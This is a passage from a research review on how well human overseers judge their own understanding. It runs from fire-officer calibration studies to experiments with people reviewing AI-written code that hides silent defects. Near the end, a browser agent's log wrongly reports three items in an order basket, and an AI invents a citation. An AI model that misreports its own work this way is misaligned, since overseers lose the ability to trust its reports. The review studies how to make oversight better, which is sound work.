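McGuinness also reported that all five teams tended to be underconfident, with calibration biases as low as −0.26 for team A. To calculate these figures, he converted the players' words into numbers. His results are consistent with a scale on which "very low" counts as 0% and "very high" as 100%.

That scale doesn't suit true/false questions, because a person who guesses has a 50% chance of being right. The team told players to mark "very low" when they were guessing. A player who guessed every answer and marked "very low" each time would get about half right and have a bias of −0.50, despite being perfectly calibrated.

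In slides for the same conference, McGuinness instead ran the scale from 50% to 100%. On that scale, every team was overconfident, and team A went from worst calibrated to best. This version still assumes that players who ticked "very high" meant they were certain. The last two rows of the table show the bias recalculated from the slides' figures under other assumptions, with the five labels evenly spaced throughout.

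| "Very low" means | "Very high" means | Bias of team A | Range across the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | −0.26 | −0.26 to −0.07 |
| 50% | 100% | +0.07 | +0.07 to +0.15 |
| 50% | 90% | +0.03 | +0.03 to +0.09 |
| 50% | 80% | −0.02 | −0.03 to +0.03 |

The exercise therefore can't establish whether the players were overconfident or underconfident. It shows only that team A was the least confident, because the teams rank in the same order on every scale.

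Testers can avoid the problem by asking for confidence as a percentage from 50 to 100 and explaining that 50 means a guess. McGuinness describes a driving study by Lee and colleagues (1997) that did this. Older drivers answered slightly fewer questions correctly than younger ones and were clearly overconfident, while younger drivers were better calibrated. Confidence ratings in words are still good enough for type 2 analysis, which depends only on which answers a person was more sure of.

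### Incident commanders at simulated fires

A later version of the method, QASA, uses A′ instead of d′ and a four-point confidence scale from "guess" to "certain". Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, recommend at least 20 statements for each scenario, because with fewer, a few answers can change the scores a great deal. They call the score from the answers "actual awareness" and the score from the confidence ratings "perceived awareness".

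In *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias*, Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues (2022) gave the test to 19 British fire officers who command major incidents. Each officer managed a simulated fire at a school and, about a year later, another at a care facility. Their colleagues assessed how they commanded, and an officer who failed could lose pay and status. Immediately after each exercise, the officers judged 24 or 28 statements about it, such as that six people had been unaccounted for in the first report.

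Officers' actual and perceived awareness did not correlate significantly at either fire (−0.04 and −0.34), so those who felt surest of their answers were not the ones who knew most. Officers who were confident at the first fire also tended to be confident at the second (0.52), but actual awareness at the first fire did not predict actual awareness at the second (−0.11). Confidence seems to have depended more on the officer than on how well he had followed the fire.

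Confidence and knowledge could still be related despite these results. With 19 people, a correlation of −0.04 is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.4. The test may also be poor at ranking individuals, which could hide a real link. When Edgar and colleagues tried 42 statements about a factory fire on 35 firefighters, those who did well on some statements did no better than the others on the rest (a reliability coefficient of −0.01).

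The averages are no better as evidence of overconfidence, because the scales for perceived and actual awareness aren't comparable. Both run from −100 to 100, but an officer who guessed every answer and said so would score about 0 for actual awareness and −100 for perceived awareness. So the 18-point gap at the second fire, where perceived awareness averaged 77 and actual awareness 59, isn't a calibration bias. *Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity* reports nearly equal averages for 22 firefighters, 46 for actual and 47 for perceived awareness, but this doesn't show that they were well calibrated either.

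### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. It arises largely because confidence changes less than accuracy does. If a reviewer's confidence averages 80% on every test, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points on a test where she gets 60% right and underconfident by 10 points on one where she gets 90% right.

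*Measuring Decision Accuracy and Confidence of Mock Air Defence Operators* (Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump, 2018) tested 60 people with no naval experience on 30 decisions in a simulated ship's operations room. For each decision, participants chose one of three options and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Their choices matched the option naval experts considered best in 45% of cases, compared with 33% for random choice. Accuracy was about 53% on the most critical decisions and 36% on the least critical, but average confidence was nearly the same, at 73% and 75% of the maximum.

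The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the researchers had to convert ratings into percentages and the experts considered the options fairly close in merit. Confidence averaged 71% for correct decisions and 72% for incorrect ones, so participants had almost no sense of when they were wrong, and this result doesn't depend on the conversion. Their SART scores correlated at 0.63 with confidence but not significantly with accuracy, which supports Endsley's view that SART partly measures confidence.

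Experts are overconfident on hard questions too. Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011), in *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, gave SAGAT questions to 16 fighter pilots in simulated air combat and asked how confident they were in their answers. The pilots were least accurate and most overconfident when they predicted what would happen next. Overseers of AI agents may have the same weakness when they predict the effects of a change.

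Part of the hard-easy effect is arithmetic, because people can't be overconfident when they get every question right or underconfident when they get every question wrong. A tester can also make almost anyone look overconfident by choosing trick questions. To estimate how overconfident reviewers are in their ordinary work, an employer should draw questions from a representative sample of that work.

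### Are the least skilled the most overconfident?

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and sense of humour, and asked them how they compared with their peers. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of their peers but thought they had done better than about 62%. The best students somewhat underestimated their standing. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge they need to notice their mistakes. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know how rounding can go wrong can't tell that she has missed a rounding error.

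Critics object that much of this pattern would appear even if skill made no difference to self-knowledge. Suppose that people place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, that their estimates vary as much as their real standing does, and that the two correlate at only 0.2. People in the bottom quarter are on average at the 12.5th percentile, 37.5 points below the middle, so their estimates will average about 0.2 × 37.5 = 7.5 points below 65, or 57.5. People in the top quarter will place themselves at about 72.5. The bottom quarter then overestimate themselves by about 45 points and the top quarter underestimate themselves by about 15, even though estimates relate to real standing in the same way in both groups.

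This is regression to the mean. When two measures correlate weakly, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. Some of it comes from luck on the test. The bottom quarter includes people who happened to get questions they couldn't answer, and who rightly thought they knew more than their score suggested. A tester can remove this part by using half the questions to sort people into groups and the other half to measure their overconfidence.

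Whether or not regression explains her overestimate, a reviewer who knows little but believes she is above average is mistaken, and her employer has a problem. The regression objection does weaken Kruger and Dunning's explanation that lack of skill itself makes people worse judges of their own work. But they have some direct evidence for it, since weak students who received a short lesson in logic became better at telling which of their answers were right.

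Weak performers may also sense that their estimates are unreliable. *Metacognitive awareness as measured by second-order judgements* asked students to estimate their exam grade and then say how sure they were of the estimate. University students with less accurate estimates were less sure of them, regardless of their grade, but this wasn't true of secondary school students. It could therefore be useful to ask overseers who rate their own understanding highly how sure they are of that rating.

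### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often discover that they don't understand something only when they try to explain it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

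The fall was smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and there was little or none for procedures or film plots. People have usually had practice at recalling facts or retelling stories, so they know whether they can do it, but few have had to explain how a lock works. They may also mistake what they could work out by looking at a lock for what they already know.

A fall in ratings compares two self-ratings, not a rating with the truth, so it doesn't measure calibration bias. Some people might lower their ratings out of modesty after a tiring exercise, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ratings for procedures and stories didn't fall similarly.

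The experiment suggests an easy way to improve people's ratings of how well they understand a system. Before a reviewer rates her understanding of the billing program, she could write down how it turns 200 charges of 0.4 cents into a bill. Her rating might still be too high, but she would have a chance to notice what she couldn't explain, and a colleague could check her explanation against the program.

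### When to expect overconfidence

Most people are somewhat overconfident but can recognise many of their own errors, according to research cited in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*. *Metacognition in Nuclear Process Control* (Lau, Skraaning and Jamieson, 2009) reports a full-scale simulator study in which nuclear operators judged their own performance less realistically when they had to reason from their knowledge of the plant than when procedures guided them. Their judgements were also less realistic when they felt that their workload was extreme.

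Trust in automation may lead people to overestimate or underestimate their own performance. *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews* reports that, in scenarios where nuclear operators had to rely on their own knowledge, those with high trust in the automation overestimated their performance, those with low trust underestimated it, and those with intermediate trust judged it realistically. In scenarios covered by rules, trust and self-assessment were unrelated. The results don't show whether trust caused the misjudgements, since some people may rate both the machine and themselves generously.

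Both studies concern how well operators thought they had performed, not how confident they were in particular answers. *The Specificity of Metacognition in Nuclear Process Control*, Demas's simulator study of recently retired operators, dealt more directly with awareness. It found that the operators could distinguish how well they had done the task from how aware they had been. But scores on the awareness test, the Process Overview Measure, did not correlate with scenario difficulty or other measures of performance, so they are a doubtful standard for judging the operators' self-knowledge.

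Employers probably can't avoid overconfidence by hiring people with better memory or concentration. *Individual differences in higher-level cognitive abilities do not predict overconfidence* compared how aware people thought they were with how aware they actually were in a demanding air traffic control simulation, and found that cognitive abilities didn't predict who would be overconfident.

Practice with feedback is more promising. Weather forecasters, who give probabilities for years and soon learn whether it rained, are quite well calibrated, according to a 1981 review summarised in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023). Training can help other people, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that the benefits carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. People may also just learn to lower their confidence by a fixed amount, which would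 make them underconfident when the next task is easier.

Overconfidence is therefore most likely when overseers make hard predictions, work without a procedure, or seldom find out that they were wrong. It is least likely on easy, familiar questions with prompt feedback, where they may be underconfident. For example, a reviewer can learn how far to trust her judgement of a kind of fault if a test fails within minutes, but not if the fault is a billing error that no customer reports.

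## Do people who feel they understand an AI model predict it better?

Most of the tests described so far asked people about a battle, a fire or a power plant. Researchers who study explanations of AI models have made similar comparisons for system knowledge by asking people to rate how well they understand a model, or how good an explanation of it is, and then testing whether they can predict its behavior. The ratings are usually only weakly related to the test results. However, most of the participants had no special training, and many of the models were simple.

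### Four tests of understanding

Researchers have four main ways to test whether someone understands a model. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the model would do if the input changed in a particular way. Researchers can also ask people to find the model's errors, or to explain in their own words how it works ("explaining back").

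Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has at least 60 points. Applicants get one point for each £1,000 of yearly income and 20 for a clean credit record, and lose 15 if they have been self-employed for less than five years. People who take the test have to work out these rules from past decisions or explanations.

| Test | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | An applicant earns £45,000, has a clean record and has been self-employed for two years. Will the model approve the loan? | No (45 + 20 − 15 = 50) |
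| Counterfactual simulation | The model rejected that applicant. What would it do if she had been self-employed for six years? | Approve (45 + 20 = 65) |
| Finding errors | The model rejected an employee who earns £42,000, because of a missed payment. The payment belonged to someone else with the same name. Is the rejection correct? | No (42 + 20 = 62) |
| Explaining back | How does the model treat people who recently became self-employed? | It takes off 15 points, which a high income can make up for |

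Someone who believes the model rejects everyone in their first five years of self-employment would get both prediction questions right. Asking them to explain the model back would reveal the mistake, and so would a prediction question about a newly self-employed applicant who earns £55,000.

People can also predict a model well without knowing anything about it. If a model judges 90% of applicants correctly, a good judge of applicants will agree with it most of the time. Testers can prevent this by using equal numbers of cases the model gets right and wrong, so that someone who judges every applicant correctly matches the model only half the time. They can also hide the names of some features. A person who has to say what happens when "Unnamed Attribute 1" rises from 40 to 70 can't rely on common sense about income or exam grades.

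### Ratings, predictions and errors

Two studies in 2020 compared tests of this kind with people's ratings. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students learned about either a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative or one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They predicted the model's outputs without explanations, then predicted the same outputs again with one of five kinds of explanation.

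Without explanations, the students predicted the review model correctly 63% of the time and the income model 71% of the time. Explanations made a statistically significant difference in only two of 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the model's answer, improved predictions of the income model by 11 percentage points. Another method, which points to a similar known case, improved counterfactual predictions by about 10 points.

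The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed them why the model had given its answer. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range for the income model was almost the same. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted accuracy, but they couldn't rule out a useful link. If accuracy rose by five percentage points with each extra rating point, students who gave a 7 would be right about 30 percentage points more often than those who gave a 1.

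The second study is more relevant to overseers because it tested whether people caught an AI's mistakes. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave an answer, which was right 75% of the time, and explained it with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

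In one experiment, 183 people predicted an AI's answers about meals. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, photographs or lists of ingredients. In a second experiment, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs but only 48% with the ingredients. Yet 63% of them preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they also trusted it more.

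After every question, these 65 people rated how well they understood the AI's recommendation. Their ratings were about the same for both kinds of explanation, even though how often they caught the AI's errors differed by 15 points. The prediction experiment didn't reveal this difference either. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people must study the explanation to predict an AI's answer but can skip it when making a decision. If so, a loan officer might do well on forward simulation and still approve the model's mistakes at work. But the study compared explanations, not individuals, so it doesn't show whether people who felt they understood the AI caught more errors than those who didn't.

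In a follow-up, 11 people thought aloud as they judged the meals, and eight preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers suspect that talking made participants study the explanations more carefully than they otherwise would. A tester who asks overseers to talk through a decision may therefore see more careful work than usual, though 11 people are too few to establish this.

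### How testing changes self-ratings

The illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil found with everyday devices, may extend to AI models. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for it in people who studied a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of each. Shading showed which details had raised or lowered the prediction, and participants could change the details to see how the prediction changed. Forty people did this under supervision on a video call, and 107 alone online.

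Participants then wrote a 50- to 100-word explanation of the model, answered eight prediction questions and saw the correct answers. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| After studying the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
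| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explaining the model significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only in the supervised group, whose members spent an average of 11 minutes on the task, compared with less than seven minutes online. Answering the prediction questions didn't significantly lower ratings in either group, but seeing the correct answers did in both. Online participants ended up rating their understanding lower than they had before they saw any explanations. This suggests that having employees write a hurried explanation won't do much to correct their overconfidence, and that they need to see their test results.

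The supervised group got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. These scores were low compared with the ratings above 4, but the questions were demanding. For most of them, participants had to choose which of five ranges contained the predicted risk. A rating of 4 meant only that they understood which features mattered more than others, and someone could know that without knowing whether the model predicted a risk of 35% or 45% for a borrower. People expected to do better than they did, but the results don't show whether those who gave themselves higher ratings also made better predictions.

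People who thought aloud during the study showed how they came to misunderstand the model. One decided that credit history determined the prediction, then found a case that didn't fit. Others remembered a rule based on a few features and overlooked another feature that also mattered. A reviewer who has watched an AI agent handle ten similar tasks could easily form a rule the same way.

Self-ratings can also fail to rise when understanding improves. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues gave 199 people either one of four explanations of a university admissions model or just a list of the features it used. Some explanations showed the model's inner workings, and some let people change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. People who saw the inner workings got about one more question right out of 12 than those who didn't, but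 they rated their understanding only 0.18 points higher on a seven-point scale, which wasn't a significant difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's complexity made people underestimate how well they understood it.

Self-ratings in the admissions study didn't reflect what people had learned, but they didn't fall either. Other researchers have nevertheless cited this result as evidence that detailed explanations can lower self-rated understanding. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes it that way and adds that later work found the opposite effect with a financial model.

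In one of the study's comparisons, self-ratings did rise with understanding. People who could change the applicant's details got about two more questions right than those who couldn't, and rated their understanding half a point higher, perhaps because they could test their guesses. But people with more technical experience also rated their understanding higher, although they didn't score higher. People with a university degree scored higher but didn't rate their understanding higher. An employer who chose overseers by self-rating could therefore end up with those who had the most technical experience instead of those who understood the model best.

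### What an explanation leaves out

One of the film reviews in Hase and Bansal's study shows how an accurate explanation can mislead. The model had classified the review as positive, and one explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. Students then predicted how the model would classify a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made a few other changes. The explanation gave no information about reviews without the word "bittersweet". Across all the explanations, seven of 13 predictions were correct, about the same as guessing.

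Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it couldn't. They answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the loan example, a chart showing that income matters most across all applicants could settle whether income matters more than credit history overall, but not whether income was the main reason for one person's rejection.

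Participants correctly judged 64% of the statements that the explanations could settle, and their confidence averaged 72. Treating the ratings as percentages gives a calibration bias of about +0.08. For statements that the explanations couldn't settle, confidence averaged 67, but accuracy was at most 39% with any of the four kinds of explanation, so the bias was at least +0.28.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were correct when the explanation lacked the information. When the information was there, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly. When it was missing, the right answer was always "cannot infer", and with two of the four kinds of explanation, people who chose it were significantly less confident than those who didn't. Some participants may have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer", but an overseer with the same reluctance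 would also be overconfident when supervising an AI.

More explanations don't necessarily solve the problem. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that decides whether to raise a credit card limit. When participants wanted information that an explanation didn't contain, they often inferred it from assumptions about how the explanation worked. Some, for example, judged a feature's importance from the shape of a curve showing how the prediction changed with that feature. Further explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct these beliefs.

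The researchers then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation can't support before offering one that answers the user's question. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Testers can check for the same weakness by asking people what an explanation leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) lists what ten types of explanation contain and leave out, which could help testers write these questions.

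### Language models and agents

A language model can explain its own answers, and the explanations may sound convincing whether or not they help anyone predict the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, would answer follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The explanations came in the second phase, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, but practice would also be expected to improve accuracy.

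Accuracy varied widely with the type of question. With explanations, people were right 84% of the time on one type and only 40% on another, which is worse than random guessing between yes and no. An overseer's score on a test like this therefore depends heavily on which questions it includes.

Many researchers now use a second AI model instead of people to test whether explanations help with prediction. This saves time, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these stand-ins can bypass the explanations. In the GPT-4 study, an AI model matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats it as established that people give better ratings to explanations that help with prediction. Even if that is true on average across explanations, a person who feels she understands a model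 may still be unable to predict it.

An agent's behavior is harder to predict than a single answer because each step can change what the agent does next. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that first-time users generally didn't know what to expect when they gave an agent an instruction. Some gave it only the first step of a task, intending to add the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Users learned by trial and error, but their understanding was incomplete and applied only to particular tasks. The study didn't score their predictions, so it can't show how well their confidence matched what they knew.

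### AI literacy and performance with AI help

Most of the general AI literacy questionnaires that employers might use are self-ratings. AI literacy means the knowledge and skills that people need to use AI well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested performance. It also cites a review that found no validated test of the full set of skills a person needs to control AI agents, such as setting an agent's permissions, recovering from its errors and checking its work independently.

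*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review and meta-analysis, found limited agreement between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their test results. According to the review, self-ratings are useful for finding out what training people want or how confident they feel, but should not be used to decide who is proficient. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also describe a mismatch between self-ratings and objective measures.

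A single study's result can look stronger than it is. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), students who rated their AI literacy higher tended to do worse on five multiple-choice questions (correlation −0.39). The p-value of about 0.21 implies a sample of only about 12 students, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.79 to 0.24.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) studied school students who used a language model for a science task, and measured their behaviour as well as their knowledge. Students' ratings of their own skills predicted neither how well they managed their use of the model nor how well they did on the task. A workshop improved how students used the model but hardly changed their self-ratings, so an employer who evaluated similar training with a self-rating questionnaire could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

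People also misjudge how well they perform with an AI system's help. Buçinca and colleagues cite two studies of this. In Green and Chen's, people who were more confident in their performance performed worse. In Lai and Tan's, people couldn't estimate their own performance accurately. Both studies predate today's language models and agents, so they can't show how large the error would be for someone who supervises an agent now. But they are a reason to check overseers' estimates of their own performance against their actual results.

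### Would trained overseers do better?

Trained overseers have advantages that most of these participants lacked. The online participants in the loan study spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, but a loan officer might use the same model for years. An overseer may also know the subject well, have more reason to be careful, and find out later which decisions were wrong. The low scores in these studies are therefore weak evidence of how well experienced staff would do.

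Technical training doesn't seem to remove the problem, however. Chromik and colleagues cite research by Kaur and others in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took charts from explanation tools at face value and failed to use them to find faults in the data or the model. They also cite a study of fraud detection in which users didn't question explanations even when researchers provoked them to. These studies examine whether experts misread explanations, but they don't compare experts' self-ratings with their test scores, so they can't show whether experts judge their own knowledge better than beginners do.

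Experience probably helps most when it includes feedback on the same model. Most participants in the loan study said that explaining the model, answering questions and seeing the results helped them judge their own understanding, and one wanted to repeat the process several times. But someone who predicts one model well may feel just as sure about its replacement before seeing where the new model fails.

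## Do people supervising AI agents know when their checking has failed?

Reviewers who approve a faulty change have usually done some checking, and if they can tell that it fell short, they can look again or ask a colleague. Experiments from 2025 and 2026, most of them with programmers, suggest that people are fairly good at noticing that they know AI-written code less well than their own, or that they checked one task less carefully than another. They are poor at noticing that they have missed a fault in a particular piece of code.

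### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent edited the code directly, and participants could read it, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand in each task, but they were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

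Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect that passed the checks for another, and failed the checks for the third, with a comment explaining what was wrong. In one silent-defect task, the agent had to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but its code also merged classes that ran back to back. Only one of the 12 people who got this version fixed the defect.

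The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how well people think they have checked. After every task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work and how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. Behavioural oversight is what people do to check, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

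### High confidence in faulty code

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Confidence averaged about 4.25 when they fixed the defect and 4.05 when they didn't, so it was almost no help in identifying failures. Sending every solution rated 3 or lower to a second reviewer would have caught at most nine of the 43 failures.

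The programmers showed poor resolution, meaning that their confidence hardly fell on the tasks where something was wrong. These figures don't show that they were overconfident in general, because the researchers chose defects that were hard to see. If the programmers handed in sound code for all the other tasks, about 80% of their solutions were sound, and someone who was 80% sure every time would have been well calibrated.

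After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done, and 26 of the 36 learned that they had missed a silent defect. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. But they caught nearly twice as many defects in the second round, so their confidence was better justified.

### Where the checks fell short

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each task. Their counts cover all 43 failures, few of which came from participants doing nothing.

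| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it successfully | 4 |

In a task about members' accounts, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

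General checks may explain much of the misplaced confidence, because someone who reruns an example and gets the right answer has made an effort and seen a good result. One participant ran the example tests and the required checks, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

In the second round, participants were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Seeing their earlier results may have helped, but the improvement could also have come from practice. Everyone saw their results, so there was no comparison group to separate the two explanations.

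The researchers also suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI's invented citation "snapped me out of it". Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. However, they fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure had made people more careful and the effect had then worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40%, not fallen to 9%. Only six people did the tasks in the order that produced the 9% figure, so chance may account for much of the drop.

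### What the programmers judged correctly

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 on tasks where people fixed the silent defect and 3.49 on tasks where they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded, and only one rated that task lower. People also rated themselves more thorough when they had spent more time or run the code more often than was usual for them.

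People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend more time or run the code more often than people who gave lower ratings, so a manager couldn't conclude that a reviewer who answers 5 checks more carefully than a colleague who answers 3. But if a reviewer who usually answers 5 answers 3 for today's change, that change probably deserves another look.

Participants rated themselves after finishing, so some who had found a hidden defect may have given themselves higher ratings because the find gave them good reason to feel thorough. To rule this out, researchers would need to collect the ratings before participants find anything.

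Self-rated skill was also related to how many of the silent defects people fixed. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The rank correlation was 0.34, but with 36 people the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the gap doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped participants who missed the defect. Time was also a poor guide to which tasks went well. People spent longer on the class-times task, which almost everyone failed, than on the accounts task, where three-quarters fixed the defect.

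Neither the glasses that tracked participants' eyes nor the watch that recorded their heart and breathing reliably distinguished successes from failures. Some eye movements differed between the two overall, but the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared tasks done by the same person.

The study was small. Its participants were aged 19 to 35, and most were intermediate programmers. Each task involved a single function, and a missed defect harmed nobody. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Experienced reviewers might catch more, but they have to review much larger changes.

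### Understanding code that an AI helped to write

Self-ratings did better in two experiments on how well people understood code they had produced with an AI's help. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers each write one short program alone and another with a language model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then put faults into all three programs. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written alone, 80% in the code they had produced with the model and 67% in the code they had never seen.

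Before this test, which they weren't expecting, participants rated their understanding of the two programs they had produced. Each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per fault found, though the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 35%. Each program contained four faults, and on average people found only about a third of a fault more in their own code. Because that difference is so small, the 18 of 33 people who gave both programs the same rating may not have overlooked much. Of the other 15, 12 said they understood their own code better.

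Participants in this experiment knew that the code contained faults, which probably helps explain why they found so many more than the programmers who faced silent defects. A reviewer at work usually doesn't know whether there are any faults to find.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a simple game. Some used an agent that wrote the code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students then answered questions about their own programs. When picking out their own code from two equivalent versions, students who had used the agent were right 59% of the time, compared with 96% for those who had used the chatbot. The groups did about equally well on questions about what would happen if the code changed.

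Students who used the agent correctly rated their understanding lower. Across all 54 students, each extra point on a five-point scale went with a score about 12 percentage points higher, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. This is one of the best results for self-ratings in any of these studies. However, the analysis combined the two groups, and students knew whether an agent had written their code, so it doesn't show how well the ratings distinguished one agent user from another. That matters more to an employer whose staff all use agents.

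The students still preferred the agent, even though they knew they understood less. One rarely reviewed its changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". A participant in *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, also seems to have known the limits of their understanding. Their program passed all 13 tests, but they scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension and said that Copilot had helped them understand the code "just a little bit, not much."

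### Judging whether the AI's work is correct

People seem to be better at judging their own understanding than at judging whether an AI's work is correct. This is probably because they can remember whether they wrote a function and how long they spent testing it, but they can't remember a fault they never saw.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 programmers on ten assertions each, written by older OpenAI models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, which indicates poor discrimination, and a criterion of about 0.3, which indicates a lean towards approving. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

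Some assertions came with a comment that left out part of what the assertion required. These incomplete comments made programmers more confident than no comment did, with average confidence of 4.25 compared with 3.99. The odds of a correct judgement were about 40% lower with an incomplete comment than with a complete one.

Neither programming experience nor Python skill predicted accuracy in this study, unlike in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. This study's larger sample is a reason to take the negative result seriously. But checking a dense logical statement by eye is different from testing a working program, and skill may matter more for one than the other.

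Clearer displays of an agent's work can also raise confidence without making people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In an early trial, one person added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the person believed it, but the basket held only two. The researchers then designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than with the old display. With so few people, the size of these effects is very uncertain.

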